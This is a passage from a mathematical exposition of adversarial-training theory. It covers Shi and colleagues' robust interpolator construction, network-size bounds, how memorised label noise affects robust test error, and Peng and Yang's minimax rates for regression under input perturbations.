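It equals 1 when |v| is at most δ, falls linearly to 0 over a further distance τ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The width τ of the slope can be any positive number up to δ.

Applying T to each coordinate of x − xᵢ gives d values between 0 and 1. The box indicator of training point xᵢ combines them in one more unit:

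Γᵢ(x) = σ( T(x₁ − xᵢ₁) + … + T(x_d − xᵢ_d) − (d − 1) ).

If x is within δ of xᵢ, all d values are 1, so their sum is d and Γᵢ(x) = 1. If any coordinate of x differs from that of xᵢ by δ + τ or more, the value for that coordinate is 0, so the sum is at most d − 1 and Γᵢ(x) = 0. The indicator is therefore 1 on the whole δ-neighbourhood of xᵢ and 0 outside a slightly larger box. The larger boxes of different training points do not overlap, because each reaches at most 2δ from its centre and the centres are more than 6δ apart.

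### The teacher and the product gate

The teacher t(x) is a ReLU network that differs from g by at most 2ζ/3 at every point. Let c be the largest value of |t|, which is at most 2. The complete network is

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ·Γᵢ(x) + c·G( t(x)/c, 1 − Σᵢ Γᵢ(x) ),

where G(a, b) is a small network that approximates the product ab. Outside all the larger boxes, every Γᵢ is 0 and the second argument of G is 1, so the output is close to t(x). Inside the δ-neighbourhood of a training point, the second argument is 0, which switches the teacher off and leaves only the training label.

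ReLU networks can multiply because they can approximate squares very efficiently. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky starts from a function h that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units are enough to compute it. Applying h to its own output s times gives a function hₛ with 2^(s−1) equally spaced teeth, and

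sq(u) = u − h₁(u)/4 − h₂(u)/4² − … − hₘ(u)/4^m

joins 2^m + 1 equally spaced points on the graph of u² with straight lines. Its error is at most 4^(−(m+1)), so each additional term reduces the error to a quarter. For a and b between −1 and 1, the product is then

G(a, b) = 2·[ sq(|a + b|/2) − sq(|a|/2) − sq(|b|/2) ],

with an error of at most 4^(−m). Ten terms already give an error below one in a million.

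The product is also exactly zero when b is zero, because the first two terms cancel and sq(0) = 0. The construction relies on this exact zero because even a small remainder of the teacher's output inside a box could leave some loss on the training set.

Shi and colleagues use the product gate throughout, but two ReLU units could also do the switching. If S is the sum of the indicators, then σ(t − cS) − σ(−t − cS) equals t when S = 0 and 0 when S = 1.

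### Zero loss on every perturbed training point

Suppose the opponent moves xᵢ to some x′ within δ of it. Then Γᵢ(x′) = 1, all the other indicators are 0, and the gate outputs 0. The network's score is exactly yᵢ, so the hinge loss is

max{0, 1 − yᵢ·f(x′)} = max{0, 1 − yᵢ²} = 0.

This holds for every training point and every permitted perturbation, so the average worst-case loss on the training set is zero. Because the hinge loss cannot be negative, the network is a global minimum of adversarial training. The calculation holds whether or not yᵢ is the more probable label at xᵢ.

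Outside the larger boxes, the teacher's error is at most 2ζ/3. The gate error is also at most 2ζ/3, so the second term adds at most c·2ζ/3 ≤ 4ζ/3. The output therefore differs from g by at most 2ζ, and since |g| is larger than 2ζ on X, the network gives the Bayes label there. Wrong labels affect only inputs in or near the boxes, which add robust test error of order n(4δ)^d.

In a one-dimensional example with δ = τ = 0.03, a training point at 0.5 has the wrong label −1, and the teacher outputs 0.8 everywhere nearby. The network outputs −1 between 0.47 and 0.53. At 0.545, the indicator is ½ and the output is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The output reaches zero near 0.547 and returns to 0.8 at 0.56. It rises by 1.8 between 0.53 and 0.56, so its slope there is 60. Reducing τ makes the affected region smaller and the slope steeper.

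Every τ between 0 and δ gives a different function with zero training loss, so there are infinitely many such networks with the same number of units. *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021) had already proved that in ordinary training, where δ = 0, infinitely many over-parameterised networks minimise the training loss and perform almost as well on new data as good networks with fewer parameters than training points.

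However, the network can reach zero training loss even with a bad teacher. If t(x) gave the wrong label everywhere, the boxes would still override it at every perturbed training point, so the same architecture also has global minima with very high test error.

The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) is positive for every finite score, so no network can bring it to zero. Shi and colleagues make it small by multiplying the network's output by ln(1/β) for a small β. On every perturbed training point, y·f(x′) is then ln(1/β) and the loss is ln(1 + β), which is less than β. For β = 0.001, the factor is about 6.9. Scaling doesn't change the sign of the score, so the clean and robust test errors stay the same.

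### How large the teacher must be

The size of the teacher follows from Yarotsky's approximation theorem in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. For any accuracy η below 1, one ReLU architecture can approximate every function on the cube whose derivatives up to order α are at most 1 in absolute value. It has a depth of order log(1/η) and at most

C·η^(−d/α)·(ln(1/η) + 1)

parameters, where C depends on d and α. The proof has four steps:

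1. Divide the cube with a grid of spacing 1/N, which has (N + 1)^d points.
2. At each grid point, store the coefficients of the function's Taylor polynomial of degree α − 1. At distances up to 1/N, this polynomial is wrong by at most (d^α/α!)·N^(−α).
3. Blend neighbouring polynomials with products of trapezoid functions that add up to 1 everywhere. At most 2^d of them overlap at any point, so the total error is at most 2^d times the error in step 2.
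4. Compute all the products with product gates, each of which takes on the order of log(1/η) units.

The error shrinks like N^(−α), so an accuracy of η requires N of order η^(−1/α) and a number of grid points of order η^(−d/α). In one dimension, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 100 grid points for α = 1 and about 10 for α = 2. In ten dimensions, it takes about 10^20 and 10^10.

The teacher needs an accuracy of 2ζ/3, which gives a size of order ζ^(−d/α)·log(1/ζ). Shi and colleagues add n for the boxes and state the total number of nonzero parameters as

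order of ζ^(−d/α)·log(1/ζ) + n.

The table gives ζ^(−d/α) without constants or logarithms. With a margin of ζ = 0.4, the more probable label always has a probability above 0.9.

| α/d | α when d = 3,072 | ζ = 0.4 | ζ = 0.1 | ζ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3,072 | 1 | 10^1222 | 10^3072 | 10^6144 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 10^40 | 10^100 | 10^200 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 9,500 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 0.5 | 1,536 | 6.3 | 100 | 10,000 |
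| 1 | 3,072 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |

Smoothness helps only if α grows in proportion to d. With ζ = 0.1 and CIFAR-10's n and d, the teacher's term falls below n when α is at least about 710. Nobody has measured how many bounded derivatives the mean label of natural images has.

### Linear over-parameterisation

When the teacher's term is smaller than n, the total is of order n. Another version of the same paper, *Is robust overfitting inevitable?*, calls this "linear over-parameterization" and explains that it means having only slightly more parameters than training points.

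This description treats d as a constant. Each box indicator has 4d units in its first layer, each with one input weight and one bias. The unit that combines them has another 4d weights and a bias. That makes 12d + 1 nonzero parameters per training point, or 36,865 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1.8 × 10⁹ for the whole training set. Shi's later slides, *Can we avoid robust overfitting in adversarial training?*, give the size for classification as ζ^(−d/α)·log(1/ζ) + nd, where the nd term agrees with this count.

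The boxes thus need on the order of nd nonzero weights, as do the robust interpolators of Li and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' way of counting weights includes zeros and gives a far larger number. The matrix between the 4dn first-layer units and the n indicators alone has 4dn² entries, or about 3 × 10¹³ for CIFAR-10.

### The norm hidden in the rate

Shi and colleagues rely on smoothness to avoid the exponential network size in Li and colleagues' worst case. But their theorem assumes only that g has bounded derivatives, while the approximation theorem they apply requires those bounds to be at most 1. They do not discuss this difference or carry out the calculations that follow.

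Let B be the largest absolute value that g or any of its derivatives up to order α takes. A network can approximate g/B to within 2ζ/(3B) and multiply the result by B. The size of the teacher is then of order

(B/ζ)^(d/α)·log(B/ζ).

*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^(s,p) norms* (2019) states the rate for functions with norm at most B, but includes the effect of B in an unspecified constant. When d/α is large, this constant can matter more than ζ.

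The formula also implies that label noise need not make the teacher larger. Suppose h is a smooth function that equals +1 on one class and −1 on the other, and every label flips with probability r. Then g = (1 − 2r)·h, and both B and the largest possible ζ are proportional to 1 − 2r. Their ratio is the same for every r below ½, so the teacher needs no more parameters when 40% of labels are wrong than when 1% are. This is expected, because the Bayes classifier is the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that better data, meaning a larger ζ, allow a smaller network, but this is true only if B does not grow along with ζ.

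### Steep targets between nearby classes

A narrow gap between the classes can make B large. The mean label g has to change by at least 4ζ across the gap, from below −2ζ to above 2ζ. If the closest inputs of different classes differ by 2ε in a single coordinate, the slope of g in that coordinate must reach S = 4ζ/(2ε) = 2ζ/ε.

For CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 and ζ = 0.4, this slope is 7.5. It could be much lower if the closest pictures differ in many colour values, because g can then change a little with each of them. If they differ by 0.212 in all 3,072 values, the straight-line distance between them is 11.8, and an average slope of 0.14 is enough. Yang and colleagues' measurements do not show how many values differ.

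Steepness also affects the higher derivatives. Since g stays between −1 and +1, it cannot keep rising at a steep slope for long, so it must bend. For α = 2, suppose the second derivative is at most K. The slope then stays above S/2 for a distance of S/(2K), over which g rises by at least S²/(4K). This rise cannot exceed 2, so K is at least S²/8. (The argument needs enough room inside the cube, which S > 8 guarantees.)

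The function sin(Sx) shows the general pattern. Its slope reaches S and its derivative of order α reaches S^α. Near the middle of the cube, no function with values between −1 and +1 can do much better if S is much larger than α. Inserting B = S^α into the size formula gives

(S^α/ζ)^(d/α) = S^d·ζ^(−d/α).

The factor S^d does not depend on α. For d = α = 10, ζ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the original formula gives 2.5. With S = 80, the corrected formula gives about 2.7 × 10^19, close to the (1/ε)^d = 10^20 of a plain grid.

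If the adversary can move inputs outside X, the teacher must also classify points within δ of each class correctly, so g must change sign within a width of only 2(ε − δ). This raises the slope to 2ζ/(ε − δ), or 10.7 in the single-coordinate CIFAR-10 case. For ζ close to ½, S^d is about (1/(ε − δ))^d, the upper bound that Li and colleagues obtained assuming only separation.

Very high smoothness can still help if ε and ζ stay fixed. For example, a polynomial of moderate degree may separate the classes with the required margin. Its derivatives beyond that degree are all zero, so B stops growing with α, and B^(d/α) stays bounded if α grows in proportion to d.

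Keeping B at 1, however, is a strong restriction when α is large. The function sin(Sx) satisfies it only for S up to 1, so it completes less than a sixth of a wave across the cube. A mean label that meets this restriction cannot alternate many times between the classes along any coordinate. The small numbers in the lower rows of the table apply to such simple targets.

### Why the exponential term is sometimes necessary

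The size formula is an upper bound, and a particular target may need far fewer parameters. If g depends on only one coordinate, a few units can place a threshold in the gap. But for the whole family of targets with B = 1, the number of parameters needed does grow with ζ.

Yarotsky's VC-dimension argument for approximation, which *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) also describes, carries over to classifiers that only need the right sign. Place a smooth bump of height 3ζ, pointing up or down, at each point of a grid with spacing s, and let X consist of small cubes around the tops of the bumps. The derivatives of order α then scale as ζ/s^α, so they stay below 1 if s is a suitable multiple of ζ^(1/α). The grid has about ζ^(−d/α) points, up to factors that depend on d and α, and the choice of bump directions can give these points any pattern of labels. A single architecture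 that can produce every pattern must therefore have a VC dimension of at least this order.

Since the VC dimension is at most of order P² up to logarithms, the number of parameters P must be at least of order ζ^(−d/(2α)). For networks as shallow as the teacher, whose depth is of order log(1/ζ), *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* gives a stronger lower bound on P for approximation, of order η^(−d/α)/ln³(1/η), which matches the upper bound up to logarithms in η.

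### Constants that grow with the dimension

Even for B = 1, the constant C in Yarotsky's theorem can outweigh everything else. The proof sets

N = ⌈( 2^(d+1)·d^α / (α!·η) )^(1/α)⌉,

where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. N is at least 1, so the grid has at least 2^d points. For d = 3,072, that is about 10^925 subnetworks, however smooth the target is. With α = d and ζ = 0.1, the table's entry is 10, but N is 6 and the grid has 7^3072 ≈ 10^2596 points. The theorem therefore gives no useful parameter count for images of CIFAR-10's size, and the table shows only how the bound depends on ζ and α once d is fixed.

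A better proof might reduce this constant, but results on a related problem suggest that smoothness alone does not remove the dependence on d. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about approximating infinitely differentiable functions from their values at chosen points. For the class of functions in the theorem, no method can guarantee a worst-case error below 1 with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ values, which is about 10^462 when d = 3,072. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) proves that, for functions with any fixed number of bounded derivatives, even estimating an integral can take a number of values that grows faster than exponentially in d.

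These theorems count the values that a method must look up. Someone who constructs a teacher may already know g completely, so the theorems do not rule out a small teacher. They do limit how well any method can reconstruct such a function from data.

### Targets with simpler structure

*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that if a smoothness class suffers from exponential growth in d, no approximation method can avoid it. One has to assume a different class or additional structure, such as data on a manifold or a function composed of simpler ones. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, also survey structural assumptions that make high-dimensional approximation tractable.

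A simple example is a mean label that depends on only k linear combinations of the pixel values. One layer can compute these k numbers, and a teacher with k inputs can approximate the mean label from them. The teacher's size is of order (B/ζ)^(k/α), again up to a logarithm, where B and the constants refer to the function of k variables. For k = 10, α = 2, B = 1 and ζ = 0.1, this is about 10⁵ before constants. The boxes still need all d coordinates of every training point, since the opponent can change any of them, so in this count they would account for nearly all of the network's parameters.

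## How much robust error memorised label noise causes

A robust interpolator assigns each wrong training label to a whole box around its training point. New inputs inside the box get the wrong label, and so do inputs close enough for the opponent to push them in. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting test error from above and below, and both bounds are proportional to the number of training points times the volume of a box. In two dimensions, memorised label noise can add a percentage point or more to robust test error. For CIFAR-10-sized images it adds practically nothing, so the observed gap must have another cause.

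Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. X is again the set of inputs that can occur, and the opponent has to stay inside it.

### Two boxes around each wrong label

Suppose each label differs from the true class with probability r, in both the training set and new data. If xᵢ has a wrong label, a robust interpolator assigns that label to every point in a box centred on xᵢ, with sides of 2δ and volume (2δ)^d. The opponent can move any input within 2δ of xᵢ into this box, and those inputs fill a larger box with sides of 4δ and volume (4δ)^d.

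Test labels are noisy too, so the Bayes classifier is already wrong with probability r, and only some inputs in these boxes become extra errors. Suppose the network outputs the true class everywhere outside the small boxes. Inside them, it is wrong with probability 1 − r without an attack, an increase of 1 − 2r. Under attack, the opponent can reach both the wrong output and the correct one from almost every input in the larger box. The network then makes a robust error whatever the test label is, so the increase rises to 1 − r.

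On average, rn training points have wrong labels. If the inputs are uniform on the unit cube and the boxes neither overlap nor stick out of it, memorising the labels adds

- r(1 − 2r)·n·(2δ)^d to the clean test error, and
- r(1 − r)·n·(4δ)^d to the robust test error.

Boxes with correct labels add nothing. The ratio of the robust term to the clean term is 2^d·(1 − r)/(1 − 2r), which is always more than 2^d.

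If a network fits the wrong labels only at the training points, its regions of wrong output can be arbitrarily small. It then loses almost no clean accuracy, and the opponent can exploit these regions only from inputs within about δ of them. The added robust error is therefore about r(1 − r)·n·(2δ)^d, and fitting the wrong labels robustly multiplies this by 2^d.

### One hundred points in a square

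Shi and colleagues give no worked example, but the formulas are easy to apply to a small one. In this example, 100 training points lie on a regular grid in the unit square, 0.1 apart, with the outermost points 0.05 from the edge. The true class is +1 everywhere, each label is wrong with probability 10%, and δ = 0.01.

The 100 boxes with sides of 0.02 have a total area of 100 × 0.0004, or 4% of the square. The boxes with sides of 0.04 cover 16%. On average, a tenth of the boxes have wrong labels. A wrong label raises the clean error rate in the smaller box by 80 percentage points and the robust error rate in the larger box by 90 points. Across the whole square, the added clean error is 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.32 percentage points, and the added robust error is 0.16 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.44 points.

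| Network | Added clean error (points) | Added robust error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the true class everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Fits the wrong labels only at the training points | almost 0 | about 0.36 |
| Fits them on the whole δ-neighbourhoods | 0.32 | 1.44 |

The robust interpolator has 10.32% clean and 11.44% robust test error here, compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier. If all the test labels were correct, the added errors would be 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Halving δ divides the added errors by four in the square, but by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

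### In what sense the construction is nearly optimal

The theorems of Shi and colleagues cover inputs that are not uniform and noise that varies from place to place. Let p_max and p_min be the largest and smallest density of the inputs on X, and let τ be the width of the slope at the edge of each box in their network. Averaged over training sets, the network's excess error is at most

- 2·p_max·n·(2δ + 2τ)^d for clean inputs, and
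- 3·p_max·n·(4δ + 2τ)^d for attacked inputs.

For every network that minimises the adversarial hinge loss, the excess robust error is at least

2ζ·R(b, 0)·p_min·n·(4δ)^d.

Here R(b, 0) is the Bayes error, the average probability of a wrong label, and ζ is the confidence margin. The factor 2ζ appears because the probability of a wrong label is always below ½ − ζ, so each affected input adds at least 2ζ of an error.

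By the paper's own definition, the density factor in the printed lower bound is 1/p_min, but the proof needs p_min. The two are equal when the inputs are uniform on the whole cube, but if p_min were 0.1, the printed bound would be 100 times too large. The proof also assumes that, for any input within 2δ of a training point, some point of X lies within δ of both. This could be false if X has a hole.

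Shi and colleagues call their construction almost optimal because both bounds on robust error contain n(4δ)^d once τ is small. The constants can still differ greatly: for the grid, the upper bound is 48% and the lower bound is 1.28%. The upper bound is so high because the proof treats every box as mislabelled. The ratio between the bounds grows without limit as the label noise approaches zero.

This upper bound overstates the robust error their network adds. With uniform inputs and a constant r, only the boxes with wrong labels add robust error, so the total added is at most r(1 − r)·n·(4δ + 2τ)^d. As τ shrinks, this approaches r(1 − r)·n·(4δ)^d, while the lower bound is at most r(1 − 2r)·n·(4δ)^d. For the grid, these are 1.44% and 1.28%, so no robust interpolator can do much better there. The gap between the two bounds widens as r approaches ½.

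In high dimensions, τ has to be extremely small for this. The slopes multiply the robust term by up to (1 + τ/(2δ))^d, which is about 10^541 when d = 3,072 and τ = δ. Shi's slides leave this factor out and give both robust bounds as (4δ)^d·n. For the same d, keeping the factor below 2 requires τ to be at most about 0.00045·δ. With δ = 8/255, the output may then have to change with a slope of about 140,000 at the edge of a wrongly labelled box.

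### When the gap disappears

Shi and colleagues conclude that a robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust and clean test error, is inevitable. They infer this from bounds of order (2δ)^d and (4δ)^d. The gap for the grid is 1.12 points, but the bounds do not prove it, because the upper bound on added clean error (8%) exceeds the lower bound on added robust error (1.28%). With uniform inputs, ζ = 0.4 and 10% noise, the printed bounds prove a gap only in five or more dimensions. The direct calculation with boxes shows the gap in any dimension.

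The gap depends on label noise. If R(b, 0) is zero, so is the lower bound. The Bayes classifier then predicts every training label correctly, and the separation between the classes makes it robust, so it is a robust interpolator with no robust test error.

The amount of robust error also depends on how completely the network fits the training set. The lower bound applies only to networks at the global minimum of the adversarial training loss, which is zero here, but a weaker bound holds if the loss is small and positive. A training point that the network does not fit robustly has a worst-case hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.04 leaves at most 4% of the points unfitted. If ten of the 100 grid labels are wrong, the network must have memorised at least six of them. Each affected input adds at least 0.8 of an error, as in the lower bound, so memorising these labels adds at least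 0.77 points of robust error. Once the average loss reaches 0.1, the network may have fitted none of the ten wrong labels, and this argument no longer gives a lower bound.

Practical networks may well leave wrong labels unfitted. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues still had 6.55% robust training error, about twice the 3.3% of wrong or inaccurate labels that Wu and colleagues cite for common data sets. Its errors could therefore have included every wrongly labelled example.

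### The same formula for CIFAR-10

The main term in both robust bounds is n(4δ)^d. With n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, a calculation that Shi and colleagues do not carry out, it is

50,000 × (32/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−2764.

The corresponding clean term is about 10^−3689. Under a nearly uniform density, memorised labels therefore cannot explain a gap of 50 percentage points, however many are wrong. Most boxes also stick out of the cube in some coordinate, which lowers the robust figure by another factor of about 10^42.

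The theorem's spacing condition rules out a large effect in high dimensions for any n and δ. Training points must be more than 6δ apart, so boxes of half-width 3δ around them do not overlap and together fill at most the whole cube. The boxes that matter for robust error have half-width 2δ, and inside the cube they are at most four fifths as long in each coordinate as the larger boxes. They therefore cover at most (4/5)^d of the cube, which is 64% in two dimensions, 11% in ten and about 10^−298 in 3,072.

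### What concentrated data change

Natural images are far from uniformly distributed. If the inputs were uniform on a smaller set of volume V, the density would be 1/V, and both error terms would grow by that factor. For CIFAR-10's n, d and δ, the robust term reaches 1 if all inputs lie in a cube with sides of 0.126, where each colour value varies over only about 32 of its 255 steps. The theorem doesn't cover data this concentrated, because it requires training points to be more than 0.188 apart, and no two inputs in such a cube are more than 0.126 apart.

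The distances that Yang and colleagues measured allow a check that needs no assumption about density. A memorised label can cause a robust error only if a test picture lies within 2δ of a training picture with a different label, or within 3δ if the slopes are as wide as the theorem allows. At their radius of 0.031, 3δ is 0.093, but the smallest distance they found between a CIFAR-10 test picture and a differently labelled training picture was 0.220. None of the 10,000 test pictures is therefore close enough for a memorised label to cause a robust error. If the test pictures are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of all pictures are close enough. The smallest such distances on MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are also larger than 3δ.

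Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a lower bound that also holds for concentrated data. It applies to every classifier that fits the training labels, whether robustly or not, and it measures errors against the true class. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the inputs, and let N be the number of boxes of half-width δ/2 needed to cover it. If

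n ≥ (8N/(μr))·ln(2N/β),

then with probability at least 1 − β, the robust test error is at least μ/4.

Any two points in the same small box are at most δ apart, so one wrongly labelled training point makes every input in its box vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal show that a limited number of boxes, each with enough probability to receive such a point, contain a large part of the data. They also prove that random label flips guarantee almost as much robust error as flips chosen by an opponent, given slightly more data and a slightly larger radius.

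The number of examples this takes depends on how concentrated the data are. If 40% of the inputs lie in a cube with sides of δ, which a single box covers, and 10% of labels are noisy, about 740 training examples are enough to guarantee a robust error of at least 10% with 95% confidence, in any dimension. Covering the whole input cube takes far more. For MNIST at δ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs at least 10^784 examples. This estimate is too high, because a box of half-width 0.1 has sides of 0.2 and about 10^548 boxes are enough, but the theorem still needs far more examples than any real dataset contains.

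A much stronger theorem would need further assumptions. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Paleka and Sanyal constructed classifiers that fit 1.01^d noisy examples but whose robust test error still tends to zero as the input dimension d grows. For d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10^13 examples.

The concentrated example also differs from CIFAR-10 in its robust training error. Two points in a cube with sides of δ are at most δ apart, so no network can fit both robustly if their labels differ. The network then has robust errors on its training set as well as on new data, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks have low robust training error.

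### How close random training points come

The spacing condition is δ < q/3, and the n^(−1/d) that Shi and colleagues cite for q is only an upper bound. Training points on a regular grid come close to this bound, but independent random points usually have a much smaller q.

The reason is the same as in the birthday problem. Among n points there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and two uniform points lie within a small distance s of each other with probability about (2s)^d. The closest pair is therefore typically at the distance where (n²/2)·(2s)^d is about 1, which makes q of order n^(−2/d). *Interpolation and Learning with Scale Dependent Kernels* (2020) proves a version with explicit constants. With probability above 1 − β,

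q ≥ ¼·(β·vol(X))^(1/d)·n^(−2/d).

*Sampling the Fourier transform along radial lines* (2016) gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest straight-line distance and finds the same order, n^(−2/d), for densities that need not be uniform. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, where d = 2, the expected smallest distance among n random points is close to √(2π)/n for large n, according to *A Comparison of Popular Point Configurations on S²* (2016). The best arrangements keep points a distance of order 1/√n apart, which is larger by a factor of order √n.

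For 100 points in the unit square, the largest radius that seems possible depends strongly on which spacing one uses:

| Spacing used | q | Largest δ under the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling n^(−1/d) | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Regular grid | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Typical random sample | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |

The grid example with δ = 0.01 would therefore usually fail with random points. About 70 pairs would lie within 6δ of each other. This violates the theorem's condition but doesn't by itself rule out a robust fit, since points with the same label can be close together. But on average, 1.4 pairs would have different labels and lie within 2δ of each other, and one such pair makes zero robust training error impossible.

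In 3,072 dimensions, the exponent hardly matters, since the ceiling is 0.996 with n^(−1/d) and 0.993 with n^(−2/d). Neither value is informative, because no two points in the unit cube are more than 1 apart, so q can never exceed ½. Whether real pictures meet the condition depends on near-duplicates, which neither formula describes.

Random spacing also limits how much error memorised labels can cause under the theorem. At the largest δ that a typical random sample allows, the boxes of half-width 2δ contain about 2/(n·3^d) of the inputs. For 100 points in the square this is 0.22%, compared with up to 44% for the grid. The result is the same for any smooth density, because two effects cancel. Concentrating the data increases the share of inputs in each box, but also brings the closest training points closer together, which lowers the permitted δ.

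### A limit that holds for any distribution

A limit that requires no condition on density, dimension or spacing follows from a counting argument that Shi and colleagues do not use. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and lie at most 2δ apart. Some point is then within δ of both, so a training set with a conflict has no robust interpolator. If a test example conflicts with a training example, every robust interpolator makes a robust error on the test example.

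If the n training examples contain no conflict but a test example conflicts with at least one of them, then every conflict among the n + 1 examples involves the test example. The number of examples involved in every conflict is two if there is exactly one conflict and at most one otherwise. All the examples come independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the test example. The probability that the test example creates the first conflict is therefore at most 2/(n + 1).

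For n = 50,000, this is 0.004%. If training sets of this size can usually be fitted robustly, the fitted neighbourhoods force robust errors on only about one test example in 25,000, whatever the label noise. Label noise can force a large robust error, as in Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, only when the training set is hard or impossible to fit robustly.

Label noise raises the robust error of trained networks far more than the boxes alone would. In the volume formula, if the test labels are correct, the added robust error stays the same as long as r·δ^d does. Paleka and Sanyal apply this kind of power law to published results for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, whose robust error was about 80% both with 70% noise at δ = 0.001 and with 10% noise at δ = 0.004. A fourfold increase in radius had the same effect as a sevenfold increase in noise, which would require a data dimension of about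 1.4. They consider such a low dimension unrealistic and attribute the stronger effect to the kinds of function that networks and training methods tend to produce. When a trained network memorises a wrong label, its output can also change for inputs far outside the small box around that example.

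## The best robust error any estimator can reach in regression

The bounds on memorised labels apply only to networks that fit their training set. Statisticians have also found a limit that applies to any learning method for regression, where the target is a real number instead of a class. Up to constant factors, the smallest error under attack that a method can guarantee from n noisy examples is the sum of the error that noisy data cause without an opponent and the amount by which the target can change within the opponent's reach.

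Inputs come from the cube [0,1]^d with a density bounded between two positive constants, and distances are in the ℓ2 norm unless another norm is named. The results are for fixed d and growing n, and the numerical examples omit constants.

### Error against the true value

Each training target is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + noise, where g(x) is the mean target at x. The learner uses the n examples to choose a predictor f. The opponent then moves a new input x to some x′ within δ of x, and the error at x is the largest |f(x′) − g(x)| the opponent can cause.

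The comparison uses the true value at the original input because the opponent changes the input the predictor receives, not the quantity it has to predict. Falsifying the floor area in an advertisement for a flat does not change what the flat is worth. So even a learner who knows g exactly makes errors under attack wherever g varies.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, worked out the smallest error that such a learner can reach. They use the sup-norm loss, which is the largest error over all inputs. A predictor that receives x′ cannot tell which x within δ the opponent started from. Let u and l be the highest and lowest values of g within δ of x′. The worst error at x′ is then

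max{ |u − f(x′)|, |l − f(x′)| } = |(u + l)/2 − f(x′)| + (u − l)/2.

Only the first part depends on f, and it is zero when f(x′) is the midpoint of u and l. The ideal predictor therefore outputs this midpoint at every x′. Its loss, V(g), is half the largest value of u − l over all x′.

For example, let g(x) = |x − ½| on the unit interval and δ = 0.1. Within δ of x′ = 0.8, g ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, so the ideal prediction is 0.3, which equals g(0.8). Within δ of x′ = ½, g ranges from 0 to 0.1, so the ideal prediction is 0.05, although g(½) = 0. The ideal predictor therefore makes the corner at ½ shallower. Here V(g) is 0.1.

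A jump in g is much worse. If g is −1 to the left of ½ and +1 to the right, the best prediction within δ of the jump is 0, which has an error of 1. Reducing δ narrows this region, but V(g) stays at 1 for every positive δ.

### The minimax rate under attack

The minimax risk of a class of functions is the lowest worst-case expected loss that any estimator can achieve on that class. Peng and Yang proved that, up to a constant factor,

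minimax risk under attack = ordinary minimax risk + largest V(g) in the class.

This holds for any class of functions and for any closed set of perturbations that lets the opponent leave the input unchanged.

The lower bound follows from two facts. Under attack, no predictor has a loss below V(g), even with full knowledge of g. The loss under attack is also at least the ordinary loss, because the opponent can leave the input unchanged. The minimax risk is therefore at least as large as each of these two terms, and so at least half their sum.

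For the upper bound, Peng and Yang start from an ordinary estimate of g and replace its value at each x′ with the midpoint of the estimate's highest and lowest values within δ of x′. If the estimate is never wrong by more than η, its highest and lowest values in each neighbourhood are each within η of those of g. The midpoint is therefore within η of the ideal prediction, and the loss is at most η + V(g). They call this a plug-in estimator because it uses an estimate in place of the unknown g.

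The plug-in estimator requires the value of δ, but the midpoint step is not necessary for the optimal rate. The original estimate differs from g by at most η at x′, and g(x′) differs from g(x) by at most 2V(g), so the loss without the midpoint step is at most η + 2V(g), which has the same order. In the sup-norm, an ordinary estimator that is accurate everywhere is already robust, up to a factor of two.

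Peng and Yang's simulations show a similarly modest improvement. With 200 training points in a square and g equal to the distance from the centre, the plug-in step reduced the error under attack from 0.0273 to 0.0221, a 19% reduction. A penalty on steep local slopes, which approximates adversarial training, gave an error of 0.0271. The radius of 0.5 that the paper states for these figures must be a misprint, since the experiment used radii up to 0.1 and V(g) alone would be 0.35 at a radius of 0.5.

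### How smoothness enters

For functions of Hölder smoothness α, the minimax risk in the sup-norm is of order

(ln n / n)^(α/(2α+d)) + δ^min(1,α).

The ordinary term, which Stone established in 1982, falls as n grows. The attack term does not depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it. Over a distance of δ, a function can change by about δ^α when α is below 1, and by about δ when α is 1 or more, because its slope is then bounded. Smoothness beyond α = 1 does not help against the opponent, because a very smooth function can still have a slope of 1.

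This formula requires a bound on every derivative. The definition in Peng and Yang's paper bounds only the highest one, so for α above 1 it allows straight lines of any slope, which leaves V(g) with no upper limit. Their later work bounds all the derivatives.

The rate is the same whether the adversary's perturbations are bounded in the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or another such norm, but the error term due to the attack can be up to √d times as large for the ℓ∞ norm as for the ℓ2 norm.

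The direction of the attack matters if the target is smoother in some directions than in others. Suppose g has smoothness 1 along one coordinate and ½ along another. With δ = 0.01, an opponent who can change only the smoother coordinate adds an error of order 0.01, while one who can change only the rougher coordinate adds one of order 0.1.

### Average error instead of the largest error

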